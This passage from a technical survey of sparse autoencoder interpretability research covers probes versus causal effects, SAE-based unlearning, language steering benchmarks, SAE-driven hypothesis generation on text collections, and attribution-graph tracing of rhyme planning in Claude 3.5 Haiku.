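| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing larger groups of features that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. Features that were high only in the probe's ranking had a much larger effect on the probe's score than those high in both, but removing them changed only about 6% of answers.

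The title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests a broader conclusion than these results support, and all of them come from one layer of one model. Removing the probe's direction changed more answers than removing any of the groups of 16 features in the table, so the direction did affect behaviour. The angle between a feature and the probe was a weak predictor, but it ignores how active the feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both angle and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. The advantage of the features high in both rankings was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half (12.2% against 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking).

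Changing the answer did not make the model more honest either. In a test on 800 statements, the edit changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit removed evidence for "True", whether or not the statement was true.

### Removing a concept

Experiments on making a model forget something show the same gap between detecting a topic and controlling the model's output. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. One feature in Gemma-2B was active on texts about natural selection and adaptation, including a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still chose the right answer with a probability above 99%. It switched to a wrong answer only when they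 held the feature at about −20. One possible reason, which Lamsiyah and colleagues raise for such experiments in general, is that a model can reach the same answer in several ways, so removing a feature it uses may have no visible effect.

With 10 to 50 features, the method removed about as much knowledge from Gemma-2-2B as RMU, an established fine-tuning method. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but seemed to damage predictions on ordinary web text less. To test whether the features' directions mattered, Farrell and colleagues kept the features as triggers but pushed the activation along random directions. This removed much less knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, but on the older Gemma-2B it worked just as well as using the features' own directions. On the older model, the dictionary may therefore have served only to detect the topic, while any sufficiently large disturbance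 was enough to remove the knowledge.

Such edits leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can recover it. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) combine SAEs with fine-tuning to make the change permanent. They find features that are much more active on dangerous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then train a LoRA adapter to reduce these features' activity on the dangerous texts while keeping the model's activations on the harmless texts close to the original.

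CRISP reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 68% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 77% to 74%, while RMU reduced it to 68%. The fluency of texts about the topic dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, still better than RMU's 0.56. The results were weaker for cybersecurity. Gemma-2-2B had a better overall score without CRISP (52.6) than with it (49.0). The unmodified model answered only 34% of the questions correctly, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and the training made its writing less fluent.

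CRISP had a better overall score than both of the fine-tuning methods it was compared with, on both models and in both fields. However, Ashuach and colleagues also trained the models to keep their writing coherent, which RMU doesn't do, so the dictionary may not account for all of CRISP's advantage. A more direct test would suppress a difference-in-means direction instead of dictionary features and keep everything else the same.

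### Controlling the language of the answer

Bad feature selection can't explain every poor result for SAE steering. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested an SAE method that uses all the features at once. They translated 70 questions into 32 languages and tried to make chat models answer in a chosen target language, whatever the language of the question. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and their average relevance.

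| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference in means on SAE features | 42.3 | – |

The SAE method averages the strength of every feature over texts in each language, then adds the difference between the target and source averages to the features while the model runs. Its score on Llama was half that of ordinary difference in means. No public SAEs existed for Aya.

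It is tempting to blame the dictionary, but the two methods also used different layers. The SAE result comes from layer 25 and the ordinary one from layer 20. At the same layer, the two directions would be closely related. If $\bar z$ is the average vector of feature strengths and $\bar e$ is the average part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

$$\mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = W_{dec}(\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}) + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-})$$

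The left side is the ordinary difference in means, and the first term on the right is the SAE version. Apart from length, the two directions would differ only by the last term. Comparing them at one layer, with edits of equal length, would therefore measure how much information about language the dictionary loses. This test was possible for Llama, which had an SAE at layer 20.

The strengths aren't comparable either, because one method scales its edit in activation space and the other in feature space. The paper lists a strength of 5 for the SAE result but elsewhere reports that 15 worked best. The SAE method's answers were still fairly relevant, but only 29.5% were in the target language, so the edit may often have been too weak. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error as a possible cause of the low percentage. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the method adds back the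 part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct after making the edit, so simple damage from reconstruction can't explain it.

The other methods show more clearly that good detection can accompany poor steering. Linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, yet they steered Llama much worse than difference in means did. The researchers also multiplied a difference in means by an inverse covariance matrix, much like the correction Marks and Tegmark recommend for detection. The resulting direction scored only 23.6 at steering, although it was computed from a hundredth as much text.

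On Llama, difference in means beat the instruction written in English for 26 of the 32 languages. Its lead is partly due to a weak prompting baseline, a single added sentence such as "Respond in German", whereas *AxBench* used tailored prompts. When the target was English, only 3.7% of Llama's answers were in English, barely more than the 3.1% of questions that were already in English. This could point to a problem with how the prompt was set up. Aya followed the same instruction 89% of the time, and prompting won overall on that model.

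Activation edits have an advantage when a model could follow an instruction but doesn't, as in Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests with users who tried to override the prompt. But an edit needs a good direction, and difference in means didn't produce one for every language. On Llama, it scored 33 for Georgian, 16 for Maltese and 50 for Swahili, while the instruction in English scored 80, 69 and 84.

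## Finding unknown patterns in large text collections

Detection and steering both start with a concept chosen in advance. A publisher with thousands of headlines and their click rates may want to know what attracts readers without having such a concept, and the most useful answers may be ones that nobody thought to test. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method for such cases, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Peng and the same four colleagues also wrote the position paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and HypotheSAEs is one of its two main examples.

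### One headline hypothesis from start to finish

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article. For each experiment, Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and tried to predict which had the higher rate. They trained on 8,800 pairs, used 1,000 to choose settings such as the size of the SAE, and kept 4,400 for the final test.

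One hypothesis that came out is that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked. Movva and colleagues arrived at it in five steps:

1. An OpenAI model turned each headline into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text.
2. The researchers trained two small TopK SAEs on these embeddings, with 288 features between them. One feature was strongly active on a headline about rescuers of a hurt dog who found "A Big Surprise". It was only weakly active on one about a cable package that might be "An Elaborate Illusion".
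3. For each pair, they subtracted one headline's feature strengths from the other's and fitted a regression to predict the winner. They tuned it so that it used exactly 20 features, including this one.
4. GPT-4o read ten texts that strongly activated the feature and ten that weakly activated it, and described the difference. It did this three times. GPT-4o-mini applied each description to 200 texts, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the feature.
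5. GPT-4o-mini applied the final description to the held-out headlines, without seeing the feature's strength. The researchers then tested whether its yes-or-no answers helped to predict clicks.

Step 3 uses a penalty like the one in an SAE's loss. For a numerical target $y$ and a table $Z$ of feature strengths, the regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

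A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the coefficients $\beta$ to exactly zero, so the researchers adjusted $\lambda$ until 20 were nonzero. For the final test, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 20, because testing 20 hypotheses makes a false positive more likely.

The surprise hypothesis passed, but it is a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.56 on its own. All 20 headline hypotheses together reach 0.69.

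### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues also looked for properties of Yelp restaurant reviews that predict the star rating, and properties of US congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007 that predict the speaker's party. They compared their method with three others, each producing 20 hypotheses per dataset. BERTopic, a topic model, groups similar texts and has a language model label each group. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the target and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model directly. The model reads labelled examples, proposes hypotheses, and proposes more after seeing examples that its first hypotheses got wrong.

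| Method | Significant on headlines | On reviews | On speeches | Total of 60 | Time and cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to apply every candidate hypothesis to every training text, which takes a lot of compute. An SAE computes all its features for a text at once, so HypotheSAEs needs a language model only for the 20 features it has selected. On the speeches, NLParam and HypoGeniC used 20,000 training excerpts, and HypotheSAEs used 114,000.

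Three social scientists who were not among the authors rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches, without seeing them grouped by method. By majority vote, they found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs (77%) both helpful and easy to interpret. BERTopic had the second-highest count, with 7 of 11 (64%).

The methods also differ less in how well their hypotheses predict the target. On speeches, the AUC was 0.70 for HypotheSAEs and 0.68 for HypoGeniC. On reviews, HypoGeniC explained 78% of the variation in ratings and HypotheSAEs explained 76%. However, one of HypoGeniC's best predictors was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which does little more than restate a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

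The count of significant hypotheses somewhat overstates the number of separate ideas, because some hypotheses overlap. For reviews, HypotheSAEs' 15 hypotheses include "rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff", "rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management" and criticism of the staff's "behavior or attitude". With 10,000 held-out reviews, small differences between these descriptions can be statistically significant.

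Older methods count words and short phrases (n-grams). An earlier study of the same Congress listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, which predict the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrases raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant. The hypotheses are also easier to understand. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, but its count doesn't show whether they were praising or attacking the companies, while the matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

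### Why a faulty feature does less harm here

Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature missed the French version of the phrase, so it was poor at detecting the concept in French text. HypotheSAEs would use a feature like this only to suggest the concept of living rooms. A language model that can read French would then look for the concept in the held-out texts, so the feature's mistakes would no longer matter.

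Bad descriptions usually fail the final test, so they tend to cause a missed discovery rather than a false one. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of 20 features on the restaurant reviews, then compared the best and worst matches for each feature. For one feature, the best description was about disputes over bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was about a restaurant responding to a complaint and explained 0.3%, which was not significant. Across all 20 features, the best descriptions together explained 76% of the variation, and the worst explained 61%.

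The researchers also proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average target between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. For a target between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

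Precision is how often the feature is active when a text fits the description, and recall is how often a text fits the description when the feature is active. The denominator is close to 1 because most features are rarely active. The descriptions' average F1 was 0.84 in the matching test. If precision and recall were also 0.84 across a whole dataset, the limit on the loss would be about 0.16. That is as large as the entire difference for the surprise hypothesis, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The support for the hypothesis comes from the held-out test.

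The test can't recover a pattern that no feature represents. It also depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. If the model tends to answer "yes" to any complaint when a review is angry, several complaints will appear to predict low ratings.

A hypothesis can also pass for an uninteresting reason. In the speeches, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, so the phrase probably shows who was running the sessions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a similar example from earlier research. Talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks are not a partisan issue in themselves.

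A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose 40 of 100 western speeches and 10 of 100 eastern speeches mention parks. Suppose also that 80% of western speeches and 20% of eastern speeches are Republican, whether or not they mention parks. In the combined data, 68% of the speeches that mention parks are Republican, compared with 44% of the others, because western speeches are more likely both to mention parks and to be Republican.

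Xu and colleagues adapt HypotheSAEs to avoid such mistakes. Before selecting features, they subtract the average of each group $g$ (here, a region) from both the feature strengths and the target:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

In the example, this removes the link between parks and party. They also give more weight to texts from small groups. The researcher needs to know which groupings matter, but not what differences to expect within them.

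### How much of the credit belongs to the SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from the methods it outperforms in several ways, so its better results alone don't show that the SAE is useful. Movva and colleagues therefore replaced only the SAE, trying single entries of the embedding, the embedding's main directions of variation (PCA), and a neural network with 20 neurons trained to predict the target.

| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Match between description and feature (F1) | Average predictive score |
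|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.84 | 0.717 |
| Single embedding entries | 30 | 0.55 | 0.706 |
| Small neural network | 27 | 0.64 | 0.699 |
| PCA | 23 | 0.55 | 0.697 |

The best evidence in the HypotheSAEs study that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) itself helps comes from comparing SAE features with single embedding entries, using the same labelling model and final test. SAE features were much easier to describe, and their descriptions overlapped less. But the version with single embedding entries, which are supposed to be hard to interpret, still found more significant hypotheses than NLParam, BERTopic or HypoGeniC. The full method found 21 more significant hypotheses than NLParam, of which roughly 15 are due to the SAE and 6 to the rest of the method. The SAE improved overall prediction very little.

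The experiment with good and bad descriptions shows that the labelling model matters too. Choosing among three descriptions per feature matters less, since writing only one on the speeches gave 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15 and reduced the cost to $0.15.

The comparison with direct prompting was not quite fair, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to describe its features. Some of the gap between them may come from the difference in language models.

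### Finding where two language models differ

The same approach can compare language models by the texts they write or predict. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of words that one model predicts better than another. They represented each word by a 768-number embedding that captures its context, plus the probability each model gave the word, and trained an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors. The two probabilities could have had too little influence beside the 768 other numbers, so the researchers scaled them up to make up 70% of each vector's magnitude.

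Tjuatja and Neubig kept features whose words showed a clear difference in probability between the models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what the words had in common. They rewrote inaccurate descriptions by hand and discarded features whose words didn't form a coherent group.

They applied this to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models, using about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other texts. The 7-billion-parameter versions predict text about equally well overall, with perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80 (lower is better). Yet comparisons between the two families produced the most distinct features. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, for example, and OLMo at commas and semicolons. The chat version of Llama had a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the base version, but was better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them, many of which involved narrative style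 or common phrases.

The researchers had found these differences in the same texts they used to train the SAE, so they needed a separate check. They used the features to pick eight strings they expected one of the larger models to write more often, then counted them in 500 texts generated by each model. Six of the eight predictions were significant at the 0.05 level. With a correction for eight tests, like the one Movva and colleagues used, only the predictions for tabs, "https" and commas would be significant. Tjuatja and Neubig compared their findings with perplexity but not with the differences a language model might find by reading the texts, so the study doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

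Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 features from an existing SAE were active anywhere in each text. For each feature, they subtracted the share of texts where it was active in one collection from the share in the other. A language model relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and summarised them in up to ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every text for the property described in each hypothesis.

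In the baselines, a language model read pairs of responses to the same prompt, listed the differences, and then summarised or grouped them. The hypotheses from the SAE described larger verified differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saves the most when there are many models to compare, because it has to process each response only once.

One finding was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Given a riddle that begins with a carton of eggs and ends by asking about a basket, its answer included a note that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before the question. Another finding was that LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes adds stray words such as "nobody" to its answers.

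The SAE mostly found specific habits such as asking clarifying questions, while the language models suggested broader qualities such as flawed reasoning. A judge can recognise a clarifying question more consistently than flawed reasoning, so scoring by verified differences may favour the SAE. Both approaches relied on a language model to write the final hypotheses, and the SAE's role was to choose what that model should look at.

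Jiang and colleagues also tested searching for texts that have a named property. SAE features matched or beat ordinary text embeddings on this task. When the query was a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. SAEs are therefore not always weak on named concepts, although the baselines here were search methods, not probes trained on labelled examples.

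### Rare patterns and direct reading

An SAE's clearest advantage is that it can count thousands of properties across every text. Jiang and colleagues used this to look for unexpected pairs of properties. For each pair of features, they calculated how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

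Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. Two features score 1 if they are active on the same 10 of 1,000 texts and on no others, and 0 if they occur together only as often as expected by chance. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

In one test, researchers hid ten texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian combined with many emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model that read all the texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the order. But the comparison favored the SAE. The language model could name at most ten correlations per attempt, while the SAE can produce a long list of pairs. The researchers also knew which pairs to look for in that list, whereas someone exploring new data would have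 to read through it.

A 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues gives a more direct comparison. They built pairs of collections from summaries of bills in Congress. Within each topic, the two collections contained different subtopics, so under health, for instance, one might have bills on mental health and the other bills on the drug industry. Each method had to find three such differences, all in social policy. The experimenters then made these topics rarer in one of the collections. The scores are F1:

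| Method | Topics equally common | Rarer | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 |
| Direct prompting, told which topics matter | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| SAE, ordinary selection | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| SAE, selection adjusted for the topics | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Random baseline | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 |

When the topics were equally common, direct prompting with a hint did slightly better than the ordinary SAE method. When they were rare, the ordinary SAE method scored higher than direct prompting but no higher than the random baseline, so this lead means little. The second and fourth rows are a better comparison because both methods used information about which topics mattered. In the hardest setting, the SAE method scored 0.534 and direct prompting 0.080. This is probably because a prompt holds only a sample of the texts, in which rare topics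 hardly appear, while the adjusted selection uses every text and gives rare topics more weight.

These results don't settle whether the best models of late 2026 have narrowed the gap. Movva and colleagues' direct-prompting baseline used GPT-4o-mini, and Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, both far behind current models. A stronger model would probably propose better hypotheses from a sample, but it would also describe SAE features better. The cost of reading every text is a separate problem. Movva and colleagues estimated that running either of their language-model baselines on 200,000 restaurant reviews would take 78 hours and more than $500, compared with 20 minutes and about $1 for HypotheSAEs. Prices have changed since January 2025, but a model would still have to read the same number of texts. A fair test would give one strong model the same budget for reading texts directly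 as for describing SAE features, and check all the hypotheses on the same held-out data.

### Patterns in texts and computations in models

All these methods analyse texts, even when the texts come from language models. Jiang and colleagues studied Grok-4's answers through Llama's activations, so their result shows that Grok-4 often clarifies ambiguities but not how it decides to. Tjuatja and Neubig used the probabilities each model assigned to words, but not the models' internal activations.

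A pattern in a model's training data can suggest how the model will behave. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in answers to maths problems. When they tested Tulu-3 on new prompts, they found that it had learned to use the phrase. It did so most readily on problems with several parts and a named character, including some about coding. Finding the internal steps that produce the phrase would require examining Tulu-3's own activations.

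## Tracing the intermediate steps of a model's computation

Researchers at Anthropic have traced the internal steps behind some outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Their best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is how the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Although it produces one word at a time, they found evidence that it plans the line, settling on the last word first and writing towards it. They had expected it to improvise, writing something sensible and dealing with the rhyme only at the end of the line.

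### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately with thousands of neurons. An SAE can show which features are active before and after an MLP, but not how one feature produces another, because that depends on all the neurons in between. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders, which predict the MLP's output using sparse features. Researchers can then follow a few of these features instead of thousands of neurons.

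Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used, a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature strengths, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

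The researchers then build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on one prompt:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is the "replacement model".
2. Add back the transcoder's errors on this prompt, and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. A source feature with strength $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of feature $t$.
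4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation by editing the original model.

Because of the freezing in step 2, the contributions in step 3 add up. If a rhyme feature has strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "rabbit" feature, it contributes 3. If another feature contributes −1, the "rabbit" feature receives 2 in total.

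### A rhyme for "grab it"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing the word "rabbit" backwards, they found an important group of features on the newline token between the two lines. Features for rhymes with "it", active at the end of the first line, fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token. These in turn fed into features that promote the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Two candidate endings were therefore active before the model had written any of the second line.

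The researchers tested this by editing features in the original model:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the newline | The line tends to end in "habit", with different words leading up to it |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and add "green" at the newline | "Green" becomes more likely as the last word |
| Make the same edit at another token | No effect |
| Add "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ends in the added word in 70% of cases |

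The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The researchers traced back from "like" and found the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

The 70% measures how well an added feature controls the line, even when the result doesn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the edited model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% doesn't measure how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

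### What a probe can add afterwards

To train a probe for this plan, someone would first have to suspect that the newline contains information about the coming rhyme, and then choose which words or sounds to look for. The dictionary supplied "rabbit" and "habit" without anyone having listed them. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that finding the hypothesis will often be harder. They say many of their findings surprised them, though this is a subjective judgement because they hadn't recorded their guesses beforehand. They concede that researchers can find some details, such as the relevant token or layer, by trying every possibility.

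Once the idea was public, researchers could test it with far fewer resources. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used difference-in-means directions on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and used 85 from each set to calculate the directions. To steer from one sound to another, they added the difference between the two sounds' average activations, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

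Steering at the last word of the first line made most models produce the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because the model also gets the sound it has to match from that word, so the edit may have changed the sound without affecting any plan. In a more informative test, Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the final word of the second line, and had the models complete them again. All 23 models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line already led towards it.

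Other studies of open models found less planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that *Qwen-3* models begin the second line with little planning. Features that recognise the approaching end of the line become active later and direct attention back to the end of the first line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the newline experiment with open models and open cross-layer transcoders. Edits at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in any of the seven settings tested, although the same directions changed the rhyme when applied at the point where the model writes the rhyming word. A test that used no transcoder also found nothing at the newline. As in Haiku, edits worked at only one position, but this was true of every direction tested, so an effect confined to one token is not enough to identify a plan.

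These findings don't refute the result for Haiku, which *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested. But they leave the specific claim about candidate words on the newline resting on one model that outsiders can't examine. Maar and colleagues' much wider sample supports the broader claim that models prepare for a rhyme before reaching it.

Even if a probe confirmed that a model had a plan, that would not show that the model uses it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced attribution graphs back from both a probe's score and the model's next word. Removing the features that mattered to the probe lowered its score but left the generated words largely unchanged. Removing the features that mattered to the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases and had almost no effect on the probe's score.

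### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the remainder is reconstruction error, which was 21.7% for the largest Haiku dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model without correcting the replacement's errors. The replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. In an attribution graph, reconstruction errors appear as nodes that influence the output but have no explanation. In one example graph, features linked 61% of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. When a request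 for malware contained scrambled words, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can copy "Sally" from the earlier mention. The graph shows where "Sally" came from, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made the graph essentially useless.

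Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement model's output matches the original model's on the original prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. To test that, the researchers made the same edits in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

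*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be accurate and still misrepresent a model's computation. The researchers built a tiny model that checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer evaluates each pair, and the second combines the results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, so a graph built from the transcoder would show the model's two-step computation as a single step.

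The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes to two layers with a decoder vector of length 1 for each. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is at most 1.41 times that of a feature writing to one layer, whereas two separate features would incur twice that feature's penalty. An online write-up of the same work gives indirect evidence from Gemma-2-2B, where nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while with ordinary transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly.

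### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

A missing step matters most when we want to know whether a model reasons in steps at all. Lindsey and colleagues examined this with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with features for naming a capital, to "Austin". It also contained a shortcut straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

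Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this analysis on Llama-3.1-8B using the model's own neurons. Researchers had largely avoided neurons because each can take part in many concepts, and circuits built from them had seemed too large. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' values inside the MLP instead of the MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. They also estimated each neuron's influence with a different method, RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for a given prompt and needs only one backward pass.

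They first compared neurons with SAE features on choosing the right verb form, such as "do" or "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured the model's preference $m$ for the correct verb:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the averaged model and 3.6 for the circuit, then the faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test removes the circuit and checks whether the preference disappears.

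Circuits built from values inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output. With the older method for estimating influence, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but RelP removed this difference. Circuits of about 200 neurons then scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

On the Dallas question, tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with informative labels, which formed six groups matching those found in Haiku. Editing five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made it name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

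These results show that tracing doesn't require a learned dictionary, but they don't show that neurons are as good as learned features for discovery. The verb test measures the size of a circuit, not whether a person can understand it, and it compared neurons with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features clearly more interpretable than neurons, but they used only neurons above a chosen activation strength and, as Arora and colleagues point out, reported no tracing results for the full set. In the Dallas case, Arora and colleagues already knew from the Haiku study which groups to expect. Their method also depended on automatic labels for the neurons, and they say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

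### Why a successful edit can mislead

Both studies support their explanations by editing the model and observing the output. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can produce the predicted output through a route the model doesn't normally use. They studied patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, from one prompt into the run on another. The copied direction can combine a part that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output with an unrelated part that could affect the output but is normally dormant.

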